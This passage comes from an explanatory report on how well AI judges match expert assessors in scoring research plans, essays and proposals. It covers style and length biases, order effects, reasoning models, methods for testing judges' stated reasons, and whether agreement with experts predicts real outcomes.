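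Four experts are too few to show what experts in general prefer, but their choices make it unlikely that nearly all experts share the AI judges' preference. If 96 per cent of experts preferred the pipeline, the chance that at least two of three experts who had a preference would choose the single prompt would be less than 1 per cent. If 75 per cent preferred the pipeline, the chance would be about 16 per cent, so the study can't rule out that a smaller majority of experts prefers the pipeline.

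Experts sometimes prefer familiar ideas to new ones. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026), scientists rated hypotheses that AI systems had derived from the scientists' own recent papers. They favoured ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether a hypothesis was probable than whether it was novel, although social scientists tolerated more risk than life scientists did. In TASTE, by contrast, the researchers' choices tended to correlate with novelty. An expert reading a synthesis probably wants to learn something, while an expert choosing a hypothesis to pursue also has to consider whether it is true, and judging a plan involves both.

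An obvious assumption can be worth stating in a plan because someone may have to act on it. If the charity writes that the trial depends on correct phone numbers and sets aside a week to check them, the statement is useful. If the plan does nothing about the assumption, the doctor is right to ignore it. Rewarding explicitness is therefore defensible, especially on a panel that includes non-specialists, but a judge that treats an obvious point as an insight has made a mistake.

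### Project plans by physicists and by language models

Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues compared judges' assessments of research plans in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*. For each of eight projects, an expert supplied a title, a background and a goal. A graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who worked on the topic then wrote a one-page plan, and mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote another. All 32 plans followed one template, with at most five steps, a rough time for each, and under 300 words of method. ChatGPT corrected the grammar and spelling of the human-written plans so that mistakes would not identify them.

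Four physicists, all co-authors of the study, scored every plan from 1 to 5 on four aspects without knowing who had written it. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, did the same. The physicists gave the AI-written and human-written plans practically the same average, about 3.5. Claude gave the AI-written plans an average of 4.47 and the human-written plans 3.59, while ChatGPT gave them 4.41 and 3.47. So the physicists and the AI judges scored the human-written plans about the same on average and differed almost entirely on the AI-written ones.

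The next table gives the AI-written plans' average lead over the human-written plans on each aspect, calculated from the published averages.

| Aspect | Physicists | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | +0.08 | +1.13 | +1.21 |
| Fit of the methods to the goal | −0.26 | +0.58 | +0.75 |
| Resources and tools | +0.17 | +1.21 | +1.13 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risk | −0.07 | +0.58 | +0.67 |

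The AI judges may have applied the rubric more literally than the physicists did. Under the rubric, a plan earns a 5 for resources if it precisely specifies its data, software and computing needs. When explaining how they recognised AI-written plans, the AI judges cited exhaustive lists of tools, a uniform five-phase layout and a standard step about risk. The physicists noticed similar features but also mentioned irrelevant tools and unrealistic timelines in round numbers.

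Credit for a clear layout is easy to defend, since the rubric asks for one and it helps the reader. A list of tools deserves credit only if they are the right tools. The AI judges' scores for methods are the hardest to justify, because the physicists rated the human-written plans slightly higher on methods, and a tidy layout does not show that a method suits its goal. The physicists could be wrong, though, since they were not necessarily specialists in each topic and often disagreed with one another.

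The AI judges might also have favoured these plans because they recognised them as AI-written. Both judges correctly identified which of the 32 plans were written by AI, while the physicists were right about 79 per cent of the AI-written plans and 72 per cent of the human-written ones. But a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised only 67 per cent of the AI-written plans and still scored them half a point higher on average. Liu and colleagues also found no sign that a judge favoured its own company's model, as both AI judges gave ChatGPT's plans the highest average. They conclude that the judges prefer AI-style writing in general. The AI-written plans may also have met the rubric better, and this can't be ruled out because nobody knows the plans' true quality.

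The sample has only eight human-written plans, one of them so thin that the physicists gave it 2.4. Even so, the AI judges preferred the AI-written plans in all eight projects, while the physicists preferred the human-written plan in five. Liu and colleagues also report that the AI-written plans led by more where the human-written plan was weaker, with a correlation of −0.95. Much of that correlation comes from how the lead is calculated, which is the AI-written plans' score minus the human-written plan's score. If the AI-written plans had scored the same in every project, the correlation would have been exactly −1.

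A similar contrast appears in fiction. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested stories by a reasoning model, which works through a task step by step before it answers. AI judges preferred these stories 98.3 per cent of the time, and people preferred them 58.0 per cent of the time. All five versions of the AI judge had the same preference, but three used the same underlying model, so they aren't five independent confirmations.

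### Changing the style and keeping the substance

Plans by different authors differ in both style and substance, which makes it hard to tell which a judge is responding to. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, took 600 research ideas from conference papers and had a language model write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, by making the idea longer, more visionary or more confident, or by stressing its novelty or applications. Others changed the substance, by removing the idea's support or adding a logical flaw or real information.

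When only the style changed, the AI judges' scores differed from their scores for a simple paraphrase by an average of 0.566 points. This average ignores the direction of each change, so it doesn't show that the judges always rewarded hype, and it may include some random variation.

When two versions differed in substance, the judges gave the better one a higher score in only 50.4 per cent of pairs. This does not necessarily mean they were guessing, because Ji and colleagues count a tie as a failure. A judge that tied half the pairs and ranked the rest correctly would also get 50 per cent. When a strong idea in plain language was paired with a weak one in persuasive language, the judges scored the strong idea higher in 55.4 per cent of pairs.

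Ji and colleagues then trained a second model to tell the judges what style they were reading and warn them not to reward it. The two success rates rose to 75.9 and 89.9 per cent, but the average shift caused by style fell only from 0.566 to 0.501. So the warning helped the judges recognise substance much more than it reduced their sensitivity to style.

A score that is supposed to measure the idea should not change just because the wording is grander. A judge could still defend paying some attention to style. For example, if the charity claims that its reminders are certain to raise vaccination rates, the doctor may reasonably wonder whether its staff understand why they are running a trial.

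AI judges have particular trouble assessing novelty because a plan's text doesn't show whether anyone has checked its claims. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports a pilot in which an AI judge took a citation of earlier work as a sign that an idea lacked originality. This error would reward applicants for leaving out earlier work. For example, a charity that cited previous trials of text reminders could score lower than one that had never looked for them.

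Giving an AI judge access to the literature can make overly general claims seem more novel. The same study compared 26 pairs of research ideas, each with the original researchers' version and a language model's single-attempt rewrite. Reading only the text, an AI judge found the researchers' version more novel in 19 pairs and the rewrite in 3. When the judge could also see related papers, it favored the researchers' version in 13 pairs and the rewrite in 9. The judge found competing work for the researchers' specific claims, while some of the rewrite's claims were too general to match any paper. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), which tested six models as judges of novelty, also found that searching the literature gave limited help. Judges comparing two ideas were also less reliable when AI-written ideas were involved.

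### Length, vocabulary and marks near the middle

Some of the clearest figures on length and vocabulary come from student essays. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, a report on psychology degrees at three British universities, compares the marks three AI models gave 761 essays with the official marks. The University of Cambridge (2026) announced the results in May.

The AI models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, had more complex sentences, or used a wider range of words or more words that connect ideas. These relationships were small but statistically significant, and strongest for range of words. The official marks had almost no relationship with any of these features. Extra good material is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the AI models gave longer essays higher marks, because the human markers should have rewarded it too.

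Length is easier to defend as a merit in a plan, because a plan that leaves out the ethics committee, the budget and the analysis is both shorter and worse. It is reasonable for a judge to reward a plan for covering those things, but not to give more credit for the same content in twice as many words. Length also can't explain much of the preference in the physics study, because the template kept all the plans short.

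The AI models' marks also bunched towards the middle. On average, every model gave several points less to an essay with an official mark of 75 and several points more to an essay with a 50. Some of this would happen with a second human marker. Suppose two people's marks have the same average, 60, and the same spread, with a correlation of 0.6. The second person will give the essays that the first marked 75 an average of about 60 + 0.6 × 15 = 69, because some of them got 75 partly through luck or the first marker's taste.

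But two such people would use equally wide ranges of marks, whereas the AI models used a narrower range than the human markers. On OPRAISE's measure, a value of 1 means that a model's marks are as spread out as the human ones. Values ranged from 0.47 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude Opus 4.6 at Nottingham. The researchers tried prompts that described the expected distribution of marks or told the model to correct for its tendency, but even the best prompts left the marks compressed. Combining the three models didn't solve the problem either.

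A narrow range of scores can be reasonable, because a marker who is unsure how good an essay is will have a smaller average error by staying near the middle. It becomes harmful when a decision depends on scores at the edge of the scale, such as funding only the plans that score 5.

An AI judge's narrow range of scores isn't always in the middle of the scale. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, a study of 50 bioscience essays, ChatGPT's marks were generally higher and less varied than the human marks. In the physics study, the AI judges gave the AI-written plans nearly full marks for clarity. A foundation should therefore check where its own AI judge's scores cluster before assuming that the judge underrates the best plans.

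Repeating the scoring won't remove these tendencies, such as rewarding a wide vocabulary, because the models usually give the same marks each time. When OPRAISE had the models mark 100 essays again over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99 per cent of the time, Claude 98 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 84 per cent.

### The order of two proposals

In TASTE, Baig and colleagues showed the models each pair of research proposals in both orders. Reversing the order changed a model's stated probability of preferring a proposal by up to 25 percentage points. Suppose a model gives proposal A a 60 per cent chance of being the researcher's choice when it comes first, and 35 per cent when it comes second. If a foundation showed the model the pair only once, A would win if it came first and B would win if A came second. Averaging the two answers gives A 47.5 per cent, which slightly favours B.

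If reversing the order of two plans shifts the score by 25 points, it can change the winner only when the average of the two orders is within 12.5 points of 50, so order matters most for close pairs. Nothing about a plan depends on when a judge reads it, so this shift is always an error. It is also one of the easiest errors to reduce. If a model adds the same bonus to whichever plan comes first, averaging the two orders cancels it.

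Baig and colleagues averaged across the orders in this way before calculating accuracy, but the models that shifted more still tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.46. The most likely explanation is that a model that is bad at identifying the better proposal is more easily swayed by irrelevant factors, and averaging doesn't improve its ability to identify the better one. But with only 19 models, this correlation is barely distinguishable from zero.

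Another result suggests that order is not the models' main problem. Baig and colleagues had models score one proposal at a time, so order could not affect the scores. Fable 5 reached 58 per cent accuracy this way, only two percentage points lower than when it saw both proposals.

### Reasoning models as judges

If AI judges reward surface features because they answer too quickly, having them reason first should help. *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four pairs of related models. In each pair, one model reasons before answering and the other doesn't. The models judged answers to general questions and tasks, not plans.

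The reasoning models were usually more accurate overall and better at following instructions about what to judge. Results on tests of bias went in opposite directions. LLMBar tests whether a judge rejects an answer that clearly fails to follow the instruction. BiasBench includes answers that exploit a judge's bias toward features such as length and concreteness. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, first without and then with reasoning.

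| Pair of models | LLMBar | BiasBench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 76.5 → 79.0 | 81.3 → 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 67.7 → 79.3 | 82.5 → 67.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, two versions | 59.3 → 83.1 | 81.3 → 77.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, two versions | 64.6 → 77.6 | 80.0 → 75.0 |

The BiasBench scores in the table differ in steps of 1.25 points, which suggests that the test has about 80 items. The drops for the last two pairs would then come from only three or four items each, so only the first two pairs give much evidence that reasoning made the bias worse. The table does show that reasoning failed to remove the bias.

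Huang and colleagues suggest that reasoning judges tend to check answers against a list of quality measures, so an answer that does well on those measures can score too high. This would also fit the physics study, where both AI judges ran at their highest reasoning setting and still gave the AI-written plans much higher scores. A judge that carefully checks for phases, tools and risks will find all of them in a plan written to a standard pattern.

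Huang and colleagues reduced the bias by having the judge first write an evaluation plan that separated primary criteria from secondary ones. DeepSeek-R1's score on BiasBench rose from 65.0 to 81.3 per cent with its own plan, and to 97.5 per cent when it also used the researchers' written guidance for each type of problem. The guidance may have suited these problems, so the gain could be smaller on new ones. Qwen2.5-32B, a model without reasoning, fell from 82.5 to 75.0 per cent with only its own plan.

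The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. In TASTE, Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48 per cent at low effort to 60 per cent at maximum effort, but it was the only one of five models to improve both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges on material with known answers. Quick verdicts were more accurate than long reasoning for 8 of 13 judges in mathematics, and less accurate for 8 of 13 on general tasks. A split of 8 to 5 could easily be due to chance, so neither result gives a foundation much reason to choose one setting over the other.

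Preferring concrete detail is not always a bias, either. Two experts in *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* preferred the single prompt's syntheses partly because they were more concrete. The doctor, too, would rather see "twelve clinics, randomised in March" than "a suitable number of sites". But she would give credit for the detail only if March were realistic, and longer reasoning can't establish that without local knowledge.

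## Asking judges for their reasons and testing the answers

When an AI judge gives a plan 4 and an expert gives it 2, the obvious next step is to ask both why. Both will usually give a sensible reason, but it may not be what produced the score. Their answers are more useful if every judge answers the same questions in the same order and a researcher then tests some of the answers.

### A procedure for collecting reasons

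*Reasoning elicitation* is a fixed procedure for asking judges why they gave the scores they did. The version below suits a comparison between experts and AI judges.

1. Each judge scores the plan alone, without giving reasons or seeing anyone else's score.
2. For each criterion, the judge quotes the passage that mattered most and explains how it affected the rating.
3. The judge names one change to the plan that would raise the score by a point and one that would lower it.
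4. Someone who can't see the scores sorts the reasons into categories.
5. The researcher compares the judges' scores and reasons.

The score comes first because giving reasons can change it. If the doctor has to write about the vaccination plan's timetable, she may notice a gap that she missed when she scored the plan. A researcher can measure this effect in a model by asking for a score alone in one run and for reasons followed by a score in another. The doctor can't forget her first answer, so the researcher should record her score before asking her anything else. The models in TASTE wrote a paragraph of 80 to 120 words before stating a preference, so the paper's results already include any effect of writing it.

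Assessing each criterion separately makes it harder for a judge to give the same general reason for every rating, and it may also bring AI and human scores closer together. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of graduate students writing in a second language, models tended to agree more with human assessors when the models took the criteria one at a time.

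A judge's reason can be tested if it names a change that would raise the plan's score. The doctor might predict that allowing four months for ethical approval would bring the plan up to a 4, while the AI judge might predict that adding a section on risks would bring it up to a 5. A researcher can make both changes and see whether the scores rise.

The person sorting the reasons shouldn't know the scores, because a score affects how a comment reads. "The timetable is tight" sounds like a serious objection next to a 2 and a passing remark next to a 4. The researcher should also delete phrases that reveal the score, and have a second person sort the same reasons. The researcher can then use kappa to measure how consistently the two people apply the categories.

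The final comparison has four possible results.

| | Similar reasons | Different reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar scores** | The judges probably agree about the plan | They may disagree about the next plan |
| **Different scores** | They may have different thresholds or weights | They may have different information or standards |

*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) uses a similar scheme, which separates cases where the scores match but the reasons differ from cases where the reasons match but the scores differ.

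The judges can also discuss their reasons, as TASTE's researchers did in pairs. Baig and colleagues compare that format to IDEA, an established method of expert elicitation. Discussion can bring out knowledge that a form would miss, but it also changes people's scores, so it should come last.

### Stated reasons, predictors and causes

A *stated reason* is one the judge gives when asked. A *predictor* is a reason that correlates with higher or lower scores across many plans. A *cause* is a reason whose removal changes the score.

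Suppose the doctor scores 40 plans and writes that ten of them allow too little time for ethical approval. This is a stated reason. It is also a predictor if those ten plans average 2.1 and the others average 3.4. But charities that underestimate the approval time may also write poor budgets, and the budgets could be lowering her scores. To find out whether the approval time is a cause, the researcher has to change the time allowed for approval while keeping the budget the same.

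The reasons a judge gives, the factors that predict its scores and the factors that affect them can all differ. An expert may list ten reasons when only three of them affect her scores. A model is unlikely to write that it preferred a proposal because of its position, yet reversing the order of two proposals in TASTE changed the models' answers. The models' ratings of importance predicted their choices well, but nobody changed a proposal's importance to test whether the choice would change too.

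### Hiding the question in TASTE

TASTE includes a test of all three kinds. Each proposal answers a research question, and in 18 of the 92 pairs both proposals answer the same one. The models received the same rubric as the human researchers, which includes an instruction to judge the ideas and not how well they answer the question.

Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 read the models' justifications and identify those based mainly on how well the proposals answered the question. Across five models, these made up an average of 42 per cent of justifications when the proposals shared a question and 5 per cent when they didn't. The researchers then hid the question and had the models choose again. The table shows the results for the 18 pairs with a shared question.

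| Model | Justifications that rested on the question | Accuracy with the question shown | Accuracy with the question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 49% | 31% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56% | 33% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 37% | 33% | 53% |
| **Average** | **42%** | **29%** | **47%** |

Hiding the question raised average accuracy by 17 points. On pairs with different questions, average accuracy was 59 per cent with or without the question, so the gain doesn't seem to come simply from giving the models less to read.

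The models did worse than chance when they were shown the question. A likely explanation is that they favoured the proposal that answered the question most directly, while the researchers often preferred the other one. In the discussion about whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces, one researcher objected that a proposal was "just executing the prompt". Hiding the question raised the models' agreement with the gold labels only to about chance, while 82 per cent of outside opinions matched those labels on these pairs. The models' focus on the question was therefore only part of the problem.

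Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, and a gain of 17 points is only about three more correct pairs per model. Hiding the question helped 16 of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested, but those 16 results are not independent because all the models judged the same 18 pairs.

The justifications were also a poor guide to how much the question affected each model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 40 per cent of justifications rested on the question, and accuracy rose by 34 points when the question was hidden. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 51 per cent did, but accuracy fell by 17 points. Across all 19 models, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.3 between the share of justifications that rested on the question and the accuracy gained by hiding it. With so few pairs and models, that is indistinguishable from zero, and it gives no sign that the question most misled the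 models that cited it most.

The sorting of the justifications also had weaknesses. Fable 5 classified its own justifications as well as the other models', and it could see which proposal each one favoured. But when the question was hidden, it labelled no more than 6 per cent of any of the five models' justifications as based on the question, so it wasn't applying the label indiscriminately.

Fable 5's accuracy on pairs of proposals answering different questions fell from 69 to 61 per cent when the questions were removed, and models scoring one proposal at a time also did worse without them. A question can distract a judge from the quality of two competing answers and still help it understand what each proposal is for, so a foundation shouldn't assume that hiding a grant's purpose from its AI judge is best.

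### Copying researchers' habits from examples

Justifications can also show how a model uses examples of past judgments. Baig and colleagues gave models the researchers' scores, rankings and comments on proposals for 30 questions, then tested them on pairs from the other 15. They repeated this with different splits to cover all 92 pairs. Adding the examples to the rubric raised Kimi K3's accuracy from 59 to 66 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 48 to 54. Opus 5's accuracy fell from 51 to 41, and that of the other two models in the table barely changed. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

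The justifications suggest that the models learned the researchers' habits more than their principles. In one, a model described a researcher as a cautious scorer who gave mostly 3s and marked down proposals that relied heavily on synthetic (computer-generated) data. It predicted that she would prefer the proposal based on real incidents, partly because she had lowered her score for a proposal similar to the other one. Baig and colleagues often saw models rely on a researcher's favourite techniques in this way, which they regard as a flawed shortcut. They left the examples out of their main test.

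The shortcut is partly a reasonable response to the task. The prompt told the models to predict one researcher's taste and to study how harsh or lenient the scores were, and someone who knew her well might make the same prediction. But the shortcut is a problem for a foundation that wants its judge to recognise a good plan of an unfamiliar kind. If the doctor has rejected three plans that used text messages because their budgets were poor, a judge that learns only that she dislikes text messages will reject the next plan that uses them, even if its budget is excellent.

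The evidence for copying comes from a model's stated reasons, which may not reflect what determines its predictions. Shuffling the names attached to the examples could test whether the predictions depend on each researcher's habits. If so, the predictions should change when the model has the wrong person's record.

### One omission and three classifications

Judges can give nearly the same reason but very different scores. The clearest example comes from legal essays, not plans. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 AI judges graded 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Every judge had the question, the official grading rules, a model answer and the candidate's answer.

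One question was whether a company had to pay for a refrigerator that a director had ordered. A candidate reached the right conclusion but argued from a general rule without citing the exception for people who act in good faith, which was decisive in the model answer. The grading rules allow up to 1 point for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning, 5 or 6 if the reasoning is acceptable, and 7 or 8 if it is good. They don't specify how to classify reasoning that omits a decisive citation.

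| Judge | Classification of the reasoning | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | Unusable | 1 |
| Examiner B | Good | 7 |
| Examiner C | Good | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Acceptable | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Acceptable | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Acceptable | 5.5 |

According to Akarajaradwong and colleagues, all six noticed the missing citation. More time or information would therefore do little to settle the disagreement. The exam board has to decide how serious the omission is and add that to the rules. A foundation could face the same problem if its rubric includes a realistic timetable as a criterion but doesn't specify whether one impossible date is enough to fail the whole plan.

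Three of the 15 answers, all to this question, caused most of the disagreement among the examiners. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three AI judges in the table. Without those three answers, the values were 0.73 and 0.79. The examiners agreed almost as well as the AI judges except where the rules didn't cover the case, although 15 answers give only a rough estimate.

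Of the 26 AI judges, 22 gave the three disputed answers an average of 5 or more, and none consistently scored them as low as examiner A did. Scores from a panel of AI judges would not have shown that a qualified examiner considered the omission fatal. Choosing the AI judge that agrees best with all three examiners wouldn't solve this, because two of the examiners held the more generous view.

### Reasons that don't fit the score

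Some AI judges in the Thai study gave reasons that conflicted with their scores. GPT-5.4 Mini, a small OpenAI model, regularly wrote that a candidate's conclusion was correct but the reasoning was wrong or incomplete. It still put these answers in the class for good reasoning, and gave the three disputed answers 7.5 or 8. The weaknesses it identified in writing had little effect on its scores.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote coherent legal analyses, but all 15 of its scores were either 3.5 or 7.5. It may have been making fine distinctions, as the analyses suggest, but the distinctions don't show in its scores. Rewording the rubric's criteria would probably not help, because the problem lies in how the model converts an assessment into a number.

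GPT-5.4 Nano, another small OpenAI model, came closest to examiner A. It named the missing citation as a major error and scored two of the disputed answers 1 and 0.5, but the third 5.5. A foundation that had seen only those two low scores might have concluded that the model always gives a very low score when the citation is missing.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also removed documents to test what the three AI judges in the table relied on. The judges' agreement, measured by alpha, fell from 0.77 to 0.57 without the grading rules and to 0.47 without the model answer. Their agreement therefore depended on both documents, but this doesn't show that the missing citation determined any particular score. To test that, a researcher could add the citation to the refrigerator answer, leave the rest unchanged and have new examiners grade it. If strict examiners then gave it a 7, the omission would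 explain nearly all of examiner A's low score.

### Measuring how similar the reasons are

Sorting reasons by hand is slow, so some researchers compare the texts by computer. A program turns each justification into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The *cosine similarity* of two lists a and b is

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists treated as arrows in space. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

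In *Beyond Agreement*, Cotoranu (2026) used this measure to compare two cybersecurity experts with two AI judges. All four used the same rubric to rate 71 short technical explanations, which are much simpler than plans. Cotoranu also compared the structure of their justifications using entropy, a measure of how varied the information in a text is. The AI judges' justifications were closer to each other in meaning and more stable in structure. The experts' justifications varied more, even when the experts gave the same rating.

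So two experts who both give a plan a 3 may have different reasons, and may disagree about the revised plan if the charity fixes a fault that only one of them noticed. But the greater similarity between the AI judges doesn't show that they reasoned better or more consistently, because models trained on similar text may just phrase things alike. With only two judges of each kind, the result may also be particular to those judges.

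Cosine similarity can also fail to distinguish reasons with opposite meanings. "The timetable allows enough time for approval" and "the timetable does not allow enough time for approval" support opposite ratings, but they may get a high similarity score because they differ by only a few words. Cosine similarity is therefore more useful for finding pairs of justifications to read than for deciding whether the judges agree.

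### Comparing the concerns that judges raise

Another approach is to list each judge's concerns and count how many match. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) did this with evaluations from The Unjournal, which pays experts to review working papers in economics and social science. The papers report finished research, but the experts rate them on several criteria and explain their concerns, much as judges of plans do.

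The AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, rated 45 papers that experts had also rated, and it agreed with the experts about as closely as they agreed with each other, at least by rank. After a correction for an average of several people's ratings being easier to match than one person's, its Spearman correlation with the experts on overall quality was 0.44, compared with 0.43 between two experts. Its Pearson correlation with them was 0.34, below the 0.57 between experts.

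The comparison of concerns covered 14 papers and used a later model, GPT-5.2 Pro. It measured *coverage*, the share of the experts' concerns that the model also raised, and *precision*, the share of the model's concerns that matched one of the experts'. If the doctor has four concerns about the vaccination plan, the AI judge has six, and three are the same, coverage is 75 per cent and precision is 50 per cent.

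Both measures varied widely from paper to paper. For some papers the model raised nearly all the experts' main concerns, but for others it missed important ones or raised concerns that the experts hadn't. A foundation that relied on the AI judge's list of faults therefore couldn't tell whether a particular list included most of what its experts would have said.

GPT-5.2 Pro also decided which concerns matched, and a match score of 30 per cent was enough to count. A model may match its own concerns to an expert's too readily. Klotzbücher and colleagues report that early results from manual checks are consistent with the automatic results. Low precision isn't necessarily a fault, because the model may have found a real problem that the experts missed.

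The ratings and the concerns come from different models, so the study can't show whether GPT-5 Pro reached its expert-like ratings for reasons similar to experts'. Testing this would require collecting both ratings and concerns from one model on the same papers, then checking whether papers with serious concerns received lower ratings.

### Rubrics written by the judge

A researcher can ask a model to write down the rubric it uses instead of asking about one score. Wu, Saraf and colleagues did this in 2024 work published as *Unveiling Scoring Processes* (2025). They had models score pupils' written answers to science tasks and produce the analytic rubrics behind the scores. The models' rubrics differed noticeably from the human ones, and the researchers concluded that the models often took shortcuts where human graders expected deeper reasoning. Giving the models high-quality rubrics that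 reflected human grading made their scores more accurate.

The improvement shows that giving a model a rubric can affect its scores, but not that a rubric the model writes accurately describes how it scored before. A model asked for a science rubric can produce a plausible one from the many rubrics in its training data. The rubric is better evidence of how the model scores if it predicts the model's scores on new answers, and better still if changing one of its rules changes the scores in the expected direction.

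A more detailed rubric doesn't always help. In *Grade Like a Human* (2024), detailed rubrics greatly improved a model's grading of answers in one dataset but made it worse in another. People wrote some of the detailed rubrics for the first dataset, while an algorithm generated the one for the second, so the difference could come from rubric quality as well as question type. The paper's explanation is that detailed rubrics improve grading when the model can't answer the question itself and make it worse when it can.

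Later studies have relied less on the model's description of itself. Cao and colleagues inferred weights from thousands of choices, which can reveal a preference that the judge never mentions. Huang and colleagues had the judge write an evaluation plan before judging, so that it could guide the verdict. Inferred weights don't explain why a judge gave a plan a low feasibility rating, so it is still useful to ask for reasons. A judge also may not follow its own evaluation plan, and changing the plan being judged can help check whether it did.

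### Reasons made up afterwards

A judge may decide first and find reasons later. The doctor might dislike the vaccination plan because the charity's last project went badly, then notice that the plan allows four weeks for ethical approval and give that as her reason. She could do this sincerely, because people don't fully know what influenced them. An expert's stated reasons are therefore not a reliable standard for marking the AI judge's.

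Asking a judge to write its reasons before its score doesn't guarantee that the score is based on them. The models in TASTE had to write their reasoning before giving a probability, and GPT-5 Pro had to write about 1,000 words before rating a paper. A model may already favour one proposal when it starts writing and then argue for it. It may also give a score that doesn't follow from its reasoning.

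A reason made up afterwards can still be a good one. If the ethics committee meets only four times a year, the charity needs to know, whatever made the doctor look for the fault. The objection matters much more when a researcher uses reasons to explain the judge's scores than when the charity uses them to improve the plan. The science-education experts accepted most of Claude Sonnet 4's reasons, which confirmed that its comments suited the lessons but did not show that those comments had produced its scores.

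Changing the plan gives better evidence about the judge, because the result doesn't depend on the judge's explanation of its score. But if a plan has two fatal faults, correcting one may leave the score at 1 even though either fault alone would have been enough for that score. The researcher would need to correct each fault alone and then both together. A correction can also change something else the judge cares about. Allowing four months for approval, for example, makes the trial longer, so a judge who dislikes long projects might not raise the score.

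Some changes in score are noise. When Baig and colleagues repeated the same query with the proposals in the same order, the models' stated probabilities moved by an average of 3 to 19 points, depending on the model. A researcher should have the model score the original and edited plans several times each, and count only differences larger than the usual variation between runs.

Testing experts requires a different design, because a doctor who has just scored one version of a plan will spot the edit in the other. A study can give the four-week version to some doctors and the four-month version to others. If scores for the same plan typically vary by about a point between doctors, the study needs roughly 16 doctors in each group to have a good chance of detecting a one-point effect. Few foundations can find 32 suitable doctors. A foundation can get more data from a small panel by editing many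 plans and giving each doctor only one version of each. The result is an average over those plans, so it won't explain why a particular doctor gave a particular plan its score.

Edits can't establish whether a reason should affect the score. Hiding the question in TASTE counted as an improvement because it brought the models' choices closer to those of the researchers, who were instructed in the rubric to concentrate on the ideas themselves. But a foundation that has money only for raising vaccination rates would want its judge to give a lot of weight to whether a proposal answers the question.

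## Whether experts or AI judges better predict how a plan turns out

Most studies of AI judges count a disagreement with an expert as the AI judge's error, which is fair if the aim is to predict the expert's opinion. But if the aim is to pick the plan that will work best, a disagreement counts against the AI judge only if the expert predicts results better, and agreement rates don't measure that.

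### Agreeing with the expert and being right

Suppose a foundation has many pairs of plans and later learns which plan in each pair did better. When the doctor and the AI judge choose the same plan, they are both right or both wrong. When they choose different plans, exactly one of them is right. The difference in their accuracy is therefore

AI judge's accuracy − doctor's accuracy = d × (2a − 1)

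where d is the share of pairs on which they disagree and a is the share of those disagreements in which the AI judge is right. If they disagree on 40 per cent of pairs and the AI judge is right in 60 per cent of the disagreements, it is 8 points more accurate than the doctor. If it is right in only 40 per cent of them, it is 8 points less accurate. A study of agreement measures d, but only outcomes can reveal a.

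An AI judge's rate of agreement with an expert also limits its accuracy only very loosely. Suppose the doctor picks the better plan 60 per cent of the time and the AI judge agrees with her on 52 per cent of pairs. The AI judge could be right on anywhere from 12 to 92 per cent of pairs. It would reach 92 per cent if it picked the better plan every time she didn't, and only occasionally picked the worse plan when she was right.

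It is reasonable at first to trust a doctor who has run similar trials and seen how they ended. But whether she merits that trust depends on how accurate her past predictions were, and few studies have checked the accuracy of such predictions.

### Plans that people preferred and plans that helped them

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell which plan will help them in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. They gave 126 people from university courses and online forums up to 300 multi-step mathematics and trivia questions, each with two plans written by language models. The plans were short instructions for reaching a known answer. The experiment is therefore evidence about how hard it is to predict whether a plan will help, but it doesn't test how experts judge complex plans.

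Participants saw both plans and chose the one they expected to help them more. The researchers then gave each participant one of the two at random. Participants followed their assigned plan step by step for up to three minutes, using a calculator or a web search. In total, people used the plans 4,388 times and made 5,584 comparisons.

A skilled person can succeed even with a poor plan. To allow for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of questions at the same time:

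probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question when she uses that plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. A similar formula models the time taken to reach a correct answer. Both plans in a pair are for the same question, so the plan with the lower β is more helpful.

The next table shows how often different signals picked the more helpful plan. A reward model scores responses, and developers use its scores to train other models.

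| Signal | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's preference | 58.7% | 56.3% |
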